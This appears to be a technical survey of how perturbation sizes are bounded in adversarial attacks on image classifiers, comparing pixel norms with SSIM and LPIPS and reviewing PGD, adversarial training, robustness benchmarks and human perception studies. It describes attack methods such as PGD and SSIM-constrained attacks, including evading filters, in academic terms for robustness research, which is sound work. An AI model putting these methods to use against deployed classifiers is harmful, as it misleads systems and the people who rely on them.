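# Perceptual and Wasserstein Distances as Bounds on Adversarial Image Perturbations

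## Adversarial examples, bounds and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are images. An attacker makes small changes to the pixel values of a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, and the classifier then gives it a different label, although a person notices no change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of recommendations for testing defences, notes that such changes can reduce accuracy to that of random guessing, even on tasks where the model otherwise does better than people.

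Any study of adversarial attacks must limit how much the attacker may change an image. Without a limit, the attacker could paste in a picture of something else, and a new label would not be an error. The usual limit is on a pixel norm, which is computed from the pixel-by-pixel differences between two images. Perceptual distances and the Wasserstein distance are possible replacements. A perceptual distance approximates how different two images look to a person. Examples are SSIM, which compares local statistics of the images, and LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations for them. The Wasserstein distance measures the least movement of pixel mass, counting both amount and distance, needed to turn one image into the other.

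### Threat models and pixel norms

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. A full description also covers what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of the field, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how its output responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box attacks test a defence harder because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can.

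To a computer an image is a list of numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so every image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes the attacker makes. The common norms measure its size as follows:

- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.
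- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

L1 and L2 are cases of the general Lp norm, $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and L-infinity is its limit as $p$ grows. An Lp bound allows every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, and these images form a "ball" around it. The usual bound on CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity distance of 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

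The formulas ignore the sign of each change and its position in the picture. Adding 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image with no values close to 0 or 1 makes the picture slightly brighter all over. Alternately adding and subtracting 8/255 across the pixels of the same original, in a checkerboard pattern, leaves the average brightness unchanged but covers the picture with a fine, regular texture.

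| | Uniform brightening | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| L2 distance | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Change in average brightness | +8/255 | 0 |
| Change in the contrast between adjacent pixels | 0 | 16/255 |

For every $p$, the distance is $3072^{1/p} \times 8/255$ in both columns, so no choice of $p$ or $\varepsilon$ can separate the two pictures. A person can easily tell them apart because only one has a texture.

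### Projected gradient descent

A white-box attacker looks for the allowed change that most raises the classifier's loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$. The loss is the quantity that training lowers. It is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives little probability to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this information once, moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

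$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

If no gradient entry is zero, the result is another pattern of plus and minus $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, its L1, L2 and L-infinity distances from the original image are the same as those of the brightening and the checkerboard.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger because it takes many small steps and looks at the gradient again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. In their notation, with step size $\alpha$ and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes,

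$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The part in brackets is the step, which may move the image outside the allowed set. The projection $\Pi$ then replaces the image with the nearest allowed one. For an L-infinity ball, it clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. For an L2 ball, it shrinks $\delta$ until its length is $\varepsilon$.

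The same method works for any distance in principle. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) give its general form in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. The attack takes the step of limited size that, to a first approximation, raises the loss most, then projects the result to the closest point in the ball, measured in Euclidean distance. Both the step and the projection have short formulas under L2 and L-infinity. Under another distance, either one may be an optimization problem that the attack has to solve again at every step.

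PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed image, and the case for using it is empirical. For each of several test images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the image. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

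### Training against the attack

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence by training the classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. As a formula it is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the choice of weights with the lowest average loss under that attack. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights using the perturbed images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem implies that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily.

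Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD at a bound of 8/255, labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, they trained at the much larger L-infinity bound of 0.3 and kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack. The attack used in training has to be strong, because networks trained on FGSM examples at these bounds learned to resist FGSM but had no resistance to PGD.

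### Robust accuracy and certificates

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and bound. The three CIFAR-10 figures above are for the same network and bound, which shows why the attack has to be stated. A classifier that labels an image correctly under one attack may still mislabel it under another, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the share of images that are safe from every allowed change, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 published defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported.

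Most evaluations now use AutoAttack, a fixed group of attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 remains unsolved. The robust models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares are 27% to 64% accurate under AutoAttack. Their robustness lowers their clean accuracy to between 82% and 94%, compared with 99.44% for an ordinary reference network. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a best robust accuracy of 70.69% among ten models from the public leaderboard RobustBench.

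All of these figures concern a single norm. Union accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every attack in a stated set. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses it as a main measure. It can be far below the accuracy against each attack alone. A classifier with 60% accuracy against each of two attacks could have a union accuracy anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same images.

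Adversarial training is an empirical defence; the evidence for it is that known attacks fail. A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation of a given input changes the output. One way to get a certificate is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each part of the network can take as the input varies over the ball. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, the image is certified. Such calculations overestimate the ranges, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A certificate does not cover changes outside the ball, and it does not show that the classifier ought to ignore every change inside it.

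### Two aims for a bound

Researchers bound perturbations for two different purposes, and papers do not always state which. One is to keep the change invisible. Laidlaw and colleagues formalize this with a true perceptual distance $d^*$, which measures how different two images look to people, and a threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. The other is to preserve the true label. A sticker in the corner of a photograph of a cat is visible, but the photograph still shows a cat. Invisible changes almost always preserve the label, but so do many visible ones, so the second aim allows a much larger set of perturbations.

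The second aim, or something near it, seems to suit security better. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate cropping and other obvious alterations as long as they can watch the fight. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and as of 2018 they had found no compelling example. However, invisibility is easier to test, and a classifier that fails under changes nobody can see has an obvious defect whether or not any attacker exists.

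Neither the brightening nor the checkerboard changes the label, so under the second aim a bound can admit both without harm. Under the first aim, the identical distances are a fault, because a flat shift and a texture need not be equally visible.

A pixel norm can also assign the same size to a change that alters an image's true label and one that doesn't. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) replaces the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size is imperceptible on that photograph. A bound of 19 therefore requires a classifier to label the pineapple "goldfinch", while a smaller bound excludes the harmless noise. When the true label changes but the classifier's answer does not, the paper calls the image an invariance adversarial example.

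They measured this on MNIST with 40 human judges. An automated method altered 100 digits within an L-infinity bound of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues had used for training, and at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit for 21 of them. At 0.4, the judges agreed on a new digit for 37 of 100, and for 88% of 50 digits that one of the authors altered by hand. They then tested a network certified to be 87% accurate at 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automated examples, as expected from the proof, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade digits. The proof was correct, but the L-infinity ball it covered included images of other digits.

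MNIST is easy to criticize on these grounds because its usual bounds are so large. Above 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey. Some evidence supports the criticism for CIFAR-10 too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people the 2,629 attacked test images that its best network had misclassified, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. The study assumed, but did not test, that people would classify all the remaining images correctly, which would make their accuracy over the whole attacked set 90.46%. Some of a classifier's "errors" under attack are therefore on images whose label is no longer clear.

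An ideal distance would always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task, since anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. A distance can fall short of this very strict standard and still improve on L2, but the result means that no general-purpose distance can be expected to serve the second aim perfectly.

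### Asking people

Most of the evidence on whether a distance agrees with human sight comes from two experimental procedures. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) uses both, and its collection of about 484,000 judgments covers many kinds of distortion, including lightness shifts and checkerboard artifacts.

In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, a person sees a reference image and two distorted versions and picks the one closer to the reference. Zhang and colleagues used patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and people took about three seconds per choice. A metric's choice is the version at the smaller distance from the reference. People disagree, so a metric earns credit equal to the share of judges who made the same choice. If four of five judges prefer the first version, a metric that also picks it earns 80%. When a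 fraction $p$ of people choose one way, a person scores $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ on average against the others, which is 68% in this example. Across the six test sets the human score was 73.9% and guessing gives 50%, so a score in the high sixties is good for a metric. Zhang and colleagues call the human score a ceiling, though a metric that always matched the majority would score higher.

The weakness of 2AFC is that "closer" has no single meaning, so one person may attend to colour and another to sharpness. The just noticeable difference (JND) test avoids this because its question has a right answer. A person sees one image for a second, a blank for a quarter of a second, then another image for a second, and says whether the two images were the same. A good metric should give small distances to the pairs that people confuse. Laidlaw and colleagues ran this test on adversarial images from ImageNet-100,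 which contains every tenth class of the ImageNet photograph collection, and measured an attack's perceptibility as the share of "different" answers.

JND answers are direct evidence on the first aim, but only for a brief look. Someone who could compare the two images side by side for a minute would notice more. 2AFC results are less direct evidence, because the distortions being ranked may all be plainly visible. In neither procedure do people identify what the picture shows, so evidence on the second aim has to come from people labelling the altered images, as Tramèr and colleagues had them do with digits.

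## Structural similarity and the early case against pixel norms, 2004 to 2018

Engineers working on image compression needed to measure visible difference long before anyone studied adversarial examples. They usually used the mean squared error (MSE), the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixels. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) as a better match to human judgment. They argued that human vision is adapted to pick out the structure of objects, which does not depend on how brightly a scene is lit. A measure of image quality should therefore treat a change in lighting differently from a change in structure.

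### The SSIM formula

SSIM compares two patches, $x$ and $y$, from the same position in two images. Write $\mu$ for a patch's mean, $\sigma^2$ for its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ for the covariance, which is positive when the patches tend to be bright in the same places. The index multiplies a luminance term $l$, a contrast term $c$ and a structure term $s$. The first two use the same ratio, which is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and falls as they move apart:

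$$r(a,b,C) = \frac{2ab+C}{a^2+b^2+C}$$

The luminance term applies this ratio to the means and the contrast term applies it to the standard deviations, while the structure term depends on the covariance:

$$l = r(\mu_x,\mu_y,C_1), \quad c = r(\sigma_x,\sigma_y,C_2), \quad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

Each term may carry an exponent to change its weight. Wang and colleagues set all the exponents to 1 and $C_3$ to $C_2/2$, which leaves two factors:

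$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = S_1 S_2, \quad S_1 = l, \quad S_2 = \frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The constants keep the ratios stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. To get each constant, the range of pixel values is multiplied by 0.01 for $C_1$ or 0.03 for $C_2$, and the result is squared. On a scale from 0 to 1, $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$. Wang and colleagues call these choices somewhat arbitrary, but found that their results changed little with other values.

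SSIM compares two whole images using an 11 by 11 pixel window that moves across both one pixel at a time. Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels make the centre of each window count most. The overall SSIM is the average over all windows. It equals 1 only for identical images, and it can be negative if light and dark areas swap places.

Take a patch with mean 0.5 and variance 0.0025. Brightening every pixel by 0.03 raises the mean to 0.53 but leaves the variance alone, and the covariance with the original is also 0.0025. $S_2$ is then 1, and

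$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2(0.5)(0.53)+0.0001}{0.5^2+0.53^2+0.0001} = \frac{0.5301}{0.5310} \approx 0.998$$

Now add 0.03 to half the pixels and subtract 0.03 from the rest, in a pattern uncorrelated with the patch. The mean and covariance stay the same, but the variance grows by $0.03^2$ to 0.0034. $S_1$ is 1, and

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2(0.0025)+0.0009}{0.0025+0.0034+0.0009} = \frac{0.0059}{0.0068} \approx 0.87$$

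Every pixel changes by 0.03 in both cases, so each Lp norm gives both changes the same distance, as it did for the brightening and the checkerboard in the previous section. SSIM scores them differently because each of its factors is 1 minus a squared error divided by a measure of the patch's own signal. The squared error is 0.0009 in both cases, but the divisor is 0.531 for the brightening and 0.0068 for the pattern, so the pattern lowers SSIM about 78 times as much.

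The divisor also increases with the patch's variance, so the same pattern gives an SSIM of 0.55 on a nearly flat patch with variance 0.0001 and 0.96 on a strongly textured one with variance 0.01. This roughly matches human perception, since people notice noise more in a clear sky than in gravel. *Multi-layer noise reshaping and perceptual optimization for effective adversarial attack of images* (2023) uses this effect by adjusting adversarial noise to the sensitivity of each region.

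Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each producing an MSE of 210 on the 0 to 255 scale. SSIM was 0.990 for a brightness shift and 0.917 for stretched contrast, but 0.775 for scattered black and white pixels, 0.705 for blur and 0.695 for heavy JPEG compression. They also collected people's quality ratings for 344 compressed images, and SSIM predicted these ratings better than three other measures on every criterion they used. However, compression damage differs from adversarial noise, and nobody had searched for images on which SSIM would fail.

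### Why one minus SSIM is not a metric

Like a distance, one minus SSIM is zero only for identical images and has the same value whichever image comes first. A true metric must also satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning the direct distance between two points can't exceed the length of a route through a third.

One minus SSIM violates the triangle inequality even for three flat grey patches with values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. It is 0.024 between the 0.4 and 0.5 patches and 0.016 between the 0.5 and 0.6 patches, a total of about 0.04. Between the 0.4 and 0.6 patches it is 0.077, which is larger than that total.

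Taking the square root of one minus SSIM does not generally produce a metric. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya, 2021) explains that $\sqrt{1-S_1}$ and $\sqrt{1-S_2}$ are each metrics, but $\sqrt{1-S_1S_2}$ is not. An SSIM "ball" is therefore not a true metric ball, and arguments that add up distances along a chain of images do not apply to it.

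### Necessary and sufficient closeness

Early work on adversarial examples did not treat the choice of distance as a serious problem. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) acknowledged that norms need not match perceived size, but called the choice "a fairly technical point of little importance in practice". Sharif, Bauer and Reiter disagreed in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018). They asked separately whether a norm bound is necessary for perceptual similarity and whether it is sufficient. It is necessary if every image that looks similar to the original falls inside it, and sufficient if every image inside it looks similar to the original.

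To argue that images can look alike without being close in pixel norm, they use two CIFAR-10 photographs from earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues. Slight rotations and shifts made a classifier label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck, though the pictures still look much the same. The changes affected at least 3,010 of each image's 3,072 values, with an L2 distance of at least 15.83 and an L-infinity distance of at least 0.87. There is no reason to expect a defence trained only inside a small norm ball to resist such changes, and Engstrom and colleagues had found that state-of-the-art defences did not.

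To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each participant assigned 25 images to one of ten classes each. One group saw originals, another saw adversarial examples meant to look unchanged, and a third saw images at a similar distance that were designed to mislead people as well as the network. Because the groups were separate, nobody could recognize an altered image from having seen the original. The attacks targeted the robust networks that Mądry and colleagues had published.

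| Distance and images | People's accuracy on originals | On examples meant to look unchanged | On images meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the study of L0, the number of pixels that differ, a member of Sharif's team edited 75 digits by hand while watching the network's output. For CIFAR-10, the team adapted a procedure from Wang and colleagues, who had moved a noisy picture of a boat up or down the gradient of SSIM while holding its MSE fixed. Starting from an SSIM of 0.30, Wang and colleagues had reached 0.93 and −0.54. Sharif and colleagues raised SSIM for the images meant to look unchanged and lowered it for those meant to mislead.

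The MNIST result is hard to dispute, and it agrees with what Tramèr and colleagues later found under L-infinity. The CIFAR-10 results depend more on the size of the bound. An L-infinity distance of 0.1, or 25.5/255, is about three times the usual 8/255. People's accuracy fell by 12 points even on the images meant to look unchanged. An L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the 1.74 produced by changing every value by 8/255.

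Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to mislead people, but add that attacks might then fail too. The worry about attacks failing seems misplaced for L-infinity, since PGD already succeeds often against the same CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. So the study shows that a norm bound can allow images that look like something else to people, but not that the usual CIFAR-10 bound allows many of them. Because people only labelled the images, the study is also better evidence about whether changes preserve the label than about whether they are invisible.

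### The case for keeping pixel norms

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) criticizes pixel norms using an MNIST comparison that leaves out the digit 1. In it, L0, L1 and L2 all place a digit closer to examples from other classes than to a noisy copy of itself. The closest pair under L1 is a 7 and a 9. Goodfellow also gives the usual reply to this criticism, that norms are "convenient to implement and to study mathematically".

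Pixel norms are very convenient because they give short formulas for PGD's step and projection. They also simplify certificates, since an L-infinity ball gives each pixel a simple range from which to start the calculation.

The other part of the reply is that pixel norms make results comparable. Two defences evaluated at 8/255 are tested against the same set of images, so their robust accuracies can go in one table. appliedAI, a German organisation, notes in a review of perceptual metrics that attacks under the same kind of distance are comparable, but that the amount of perturbation in an Lp attack is not directly comparable with that in another kind of attack. A benchmark based on SSIM could also make results comparable, but researchers would have to agree on the window, the constants and the treatment of colour as well as the threshold.

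These are good reasons to keep reporting results under norms, but they give no reason to think that norms describe what people see. Researchers still use them. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) studies L1 attacks and lists Sharif and colleagues in its references. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on medical images at L-infinity bounds from 2/255 to 32/255 and measured SSIM only afterwards.

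For the vision transformers in that study, SSIM and L2 ranked the attacks almost identically, with a rank correlation of −0.97 (negative because SSIM falls as L2 distance rises). The sixteenfold range of bounds probably explains much of this agreement, since a larger bound worsens both measures. SSIM provides more information beyond L2 when an attacker can choose the shape of a change as well as its size.

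### Small shifts and the PASS score

SSIM is also sensitive to shifts, because it compares pixels at matching positions. One-pixel-wide vertical stripes that alternate between 0.45 and 0.55 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0025, as in the earlier patch. Moving them sideways by one pixel swaps light and dark, so the covariance with the original becomes −0.0025 and SSIM falls to −0.0041/0.0059, or about −0.69, even though a person would see the same stripes. SSIM falls less for broader features, but Sharif and colleagues still measured an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse photograph and its slightly transformed copy.

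Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, had already proposed a remedy, the Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS). It first aligns the altered image $\tilde{x}$ with the original $x$ using a homography, a transformation that can shift, rotate, scale or tilt the whole picture. The alignment maximizes the correlation between the two images after subtracting their means, so differences in overall brightness don't disturb it. SSIM then compares the aligned images:

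$$\mathrm{PASS}(\tilde{x},x) = \mathrm{SSIM}(\psi(\tilde{x},x),\,x)$$

Here $\psi(\tilde{x},x)$ is the aligned version of $\tilde{x}$. An image counts as adversarial only if the classifier misclassifies it and its PASS is at least a threshold $\tau$.

In practice, PASS served as a filter on finished images. The attack chose a direction from the network's gradients, searched along it for the smallest step that changed the label, and then checked the score. On ImageNet, Rozsa and colleagues generated 300,000 images and kept the roughly 250,000 that scored above 0.99. On MNIST, FGSM produced smaller L-infinity distances than a similar attack that used the gradient's values instead of their signs, but its images had lower PASS scores because it altered the background as well as the digit.

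The suitable threshold varied with the dataset and the network, and the experiments compared attacks and training sets but did not include human judgments of the images. Alignment can also hide changes that alter what an image shows. For example, turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, but a homography can in principle undo the rotation.

### Attacks with an SSIM constraint

Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, built the limit into the search itself. A direct bound on SSIM is awkward because the allowed set need not be convex, meaning that a straight line between two allowed images can pass through forbidden ones. The two factors are better behaved over the relevant range, so the attack requires $S_1 \ge \zeta_1$ and $S_2 \ge \zeta_2$ separately. It looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the following quantity small:

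$$\ell(x,\delta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(x+\delta,\,x)$$

The loss $\ell$ reaches zero once the classifier is wrong. Each $g_i$ is positive when the image violates constraint $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight on that violation. (Two further constraints keep the search in the range where the factors behave well.) Each iteration has three steps:

1. Move $\delta$ down the gradient of the whole expression.
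2. Clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1.
3. Raise $\lambda_i$ if the image violates constraint $i$, and otherwise lower it, stopping at zero.

The penalty weight on a violated constraint therefore keeps growing until the image satisfies the constraint again. An attack with a fixed perceptual penalty would have to set that weight in advance.

Hameed and György compute the constraint from the mean and variance of the whole image rather than of small windows. Once the means are subtracted, rearranging $S_2 \ge \zeta_2$ gives a Euclidean ball. The ball's centre is the original image with its contrast raised by a factor of $1/\zeta_2$, and its radius grows with the original's contrast. The constraint is therefore close to an L2 bound that adapts to each image, combined with a separate limit on average brightness. Sharif and colleagues had suggested a different threshold for each image but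 had no automatic way to set it. This constraint sets the threshold automatically, but because it uses whole-image statistics, it is not sensitive to where in the image a change falls.

On an MNIST network trained against PGD at an L-infinity bound of 0.3, PGD succeeded on 7% of test images, while the SSIM attack succeeded on almost all. Its success rate was still above 80% when only images with an SSIM of at least 0.8 counted. On CIFAR-10, with no minimum SSIM, the SSIM attack defeated three adversarially trained networks on every image. Those networks had trained against much smaller changes, which makes their failure less serious.

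The comparison with the elastic net attack is fairer because that attack, which penalizes L1 and L2 distance, also has no fixed bound. Against the defence that had best resisted PGD, the SSIM attack's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than the elastic net attack's at a minimum SSIM of 0.8 and about 20 points higher at 0.9.

Pochimireddy and colleagues developed a faster attack by holding average brightness fixed and using a linear approximation of the loss, so that each step has a direct formula. On MNIST, at an average SSIM of about 0.85, it changed the predicted label on 99.5% of images, compared with 30.0% for the best norm-bounded attack. On CIFAR-10, at an average SSIM of 0.998, the figures were 100% and 84.7%. However, after a failed step the algorithm measures SSIM from the latest image instead of the original, so the total change has no fixed limit. It also stops as soon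 as the label changes, which may account for some of its lead over attacks that use a full, fixed perturbation budget.

### High scores for different pictures

SSIM can also be high for pictures that nobody would confuse. Sharif and colleagues found a value of 0.89 between photographs of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of the photographs and a noisy copy of it. Replacing the face in a portrait with another person's gave 0.95, while adding noise to the portrait gave 0.87. Such results are easy to produce because SSIM averages over windows. If nine-tenths of the windows are identical and the rest average 0.5, the whole image scores 0.95.

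Combining distances does not easily solve the problem. Requiring an image to pass both a norm bound and an SSIM bound still excludes the rotated horse, and accepting an image that passes either one still admits the swapped face.

SSIM also has no obvious threshold above which changes are reliably invisible. Hameed and György inspected altered CIFAR-10 images themselves and judged them recognizable down to an SSIM of about 0.7, but they could still see changes in some images above 0.95. Sharif and colleagues recommended that researchers test altered images on people until a better metric exists, and Laidlaw and colleagues ran such tests in 2020 for SSIM and several other distances.

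## LPIPS: measuring similarity with the features of a network, 2018

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares the features a neural network computes from two images, whereas SSIM compares their pixel values. Researchers in image synthesis were already training models with such losses, usually built on an image classifier called VGG, because the results looked good. Zhang and colleagues developed LPIPS while testing how well these losses agree with human judgments of similarity.

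### Computing the distance

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that shows where its pattern occurs. Every position in a layer therefore has a list of activations, one per channel. LPIPS compares these lists in four steps:

1. Run both images through the same network and keep the activations from several layers.
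2. At each position, divide the list of activations by its L2 length, so that the new list has length 1.
3. Divide all the numbers in a layer by the square root of the number of positions in it. Otherwise the early layers, which have the finest grids, would dominate.
4. Join the results into one long list per image and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

Write $\hat{y}_l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ after step 2 and $N_l$ for the number of positions in that layer. The distance is then

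$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat{y}_1(x)}{\sqrt{N_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat{y}_L(x)}{\sqrt{N_L}}\right), \quad d(x_1,x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

This is the unweighted version, which Laidlaw and colleagues later used to limit attacks. The original formula gives each channel a weight and leaves out the final square root:

$$d_w(x_1,x_2) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_p \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}_{l,p}(x_1)-\hat{y}_{l,p}(x_2)\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

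Here $p$ runs over the positions in a layer, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel's difference by that channel's weight. If every weight is 1, $d_w$ is the square of $d$, so $d = 0.5$ corresponds to $d_w = 0.25$.

For example, a network with one layer, one position and two channels might produce the activations (3, 4) for image A and (4, 3) for image B. Both vectors have length 5, so normalizing them gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, so $d = \sqrt{0.04+0.04} \approx 0.283$, and $d_w = 0.08$ if both channels have a weight of 1. With a weight of 1 on the first channel and 0 on the second, $d_w$ would be 0.04.

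A third image, C, has activations (24, 7), which become (0.96, 0.28). Without the square root, the distance from A to C is 0.4, almost twice the 0.208 of the route through B. With the root, the direct distance is 0.632 and the route through B is 0.641. The unweighted version with the root satisfies the triangle inequality because it is an L2 distance between lists, while the original formula does not. Neither is strictly a metric, because different images can be at distance zero. For example, an image with activations (6, 8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), the same as A.

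### Fitting the weights

Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from people's answers in a 2AFC test. For each training example, the metric computes the distance from the reference to each of the two distorted versions. A small extra network uses the two distances to predict the probability that a person will pick the second version, and training adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Negative weights are not allowed, because with them a larger difference in some channel could reduce the measured distance between two images.

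They tried this in three ways. The *lin* variant keeps a trained classifier fixed and learns only the channel weights (1,152 for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and 1,472 for VGG). The *tune* variant starts from the trained classifier and adjusts the whole network, while *scratch* starts from random values. In the *lin* variant of AlexNet, about half the weights were zero, including 79.7% in the first layer but only 27.7% in the fifth, so the fitted metric leaves out much of what the early layers compute.

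"LPIPS" can therefore refer to several distances, and an LPIPS threshold means little without the network, weights, pixel range and software version. Zhang, Isola and colleagues distribute their software as *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, and ask users in its documentation to report which version they used. The software uses AlexNet with fitted weights by default, and has a setting that weights all channels equally. It expects pixel values from −1 to 1.

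### The BAPPS judgments

Zhang and colleagues call their collection of judgments the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS). The roughly 484,000 judgments mentioned earlier are all 2AFC answers, and a separate JND test adds 28,800 answers on 9,600 pairs. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), for example, still uses BAPPS to test low-level similarity.

The distorted patches come from three sources:

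- Traditional distortions are 20 standard operations, including noise, blur, colour shifts, JPEG compression and small warps, plus 308 combinations of operations applied in sequence.
- CNN-based distortions are the outputs of 96 convolutional networks, each trained only briefly on tasks such as removing noise or adding colour.
- Real algorithm outputs come from existing methods for enlarging images, sharpening video, colorizing pictures and generating in-between video frames. These appear only in the test data.

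Online workers gave two answers for each training example and five for each test example. Some questions had obvious answers, and about 90% of the workers got at least 14 of 15 right. Many of the real choices were hard, though. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) found that the answers were unanimous for 12,227 of the 36,344 test examples, about a third.

### Agreement with people's choices

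Zhang and colleagues report these 2AFC scores, in percent. The last column averages all six test sets, four of which contain real algorithm outputs.

| | Traditional | CNN-based | Real algorithms | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| L2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network | 60.5 | 80.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, unweighted | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
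| AlexNet, fitted weights | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |

SSIM does no better than L2 overall, which is surprising given how clearly it separated the distorted boats. Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM was not designed for geometric distortions, and BAPPS contains many shifts and warps.

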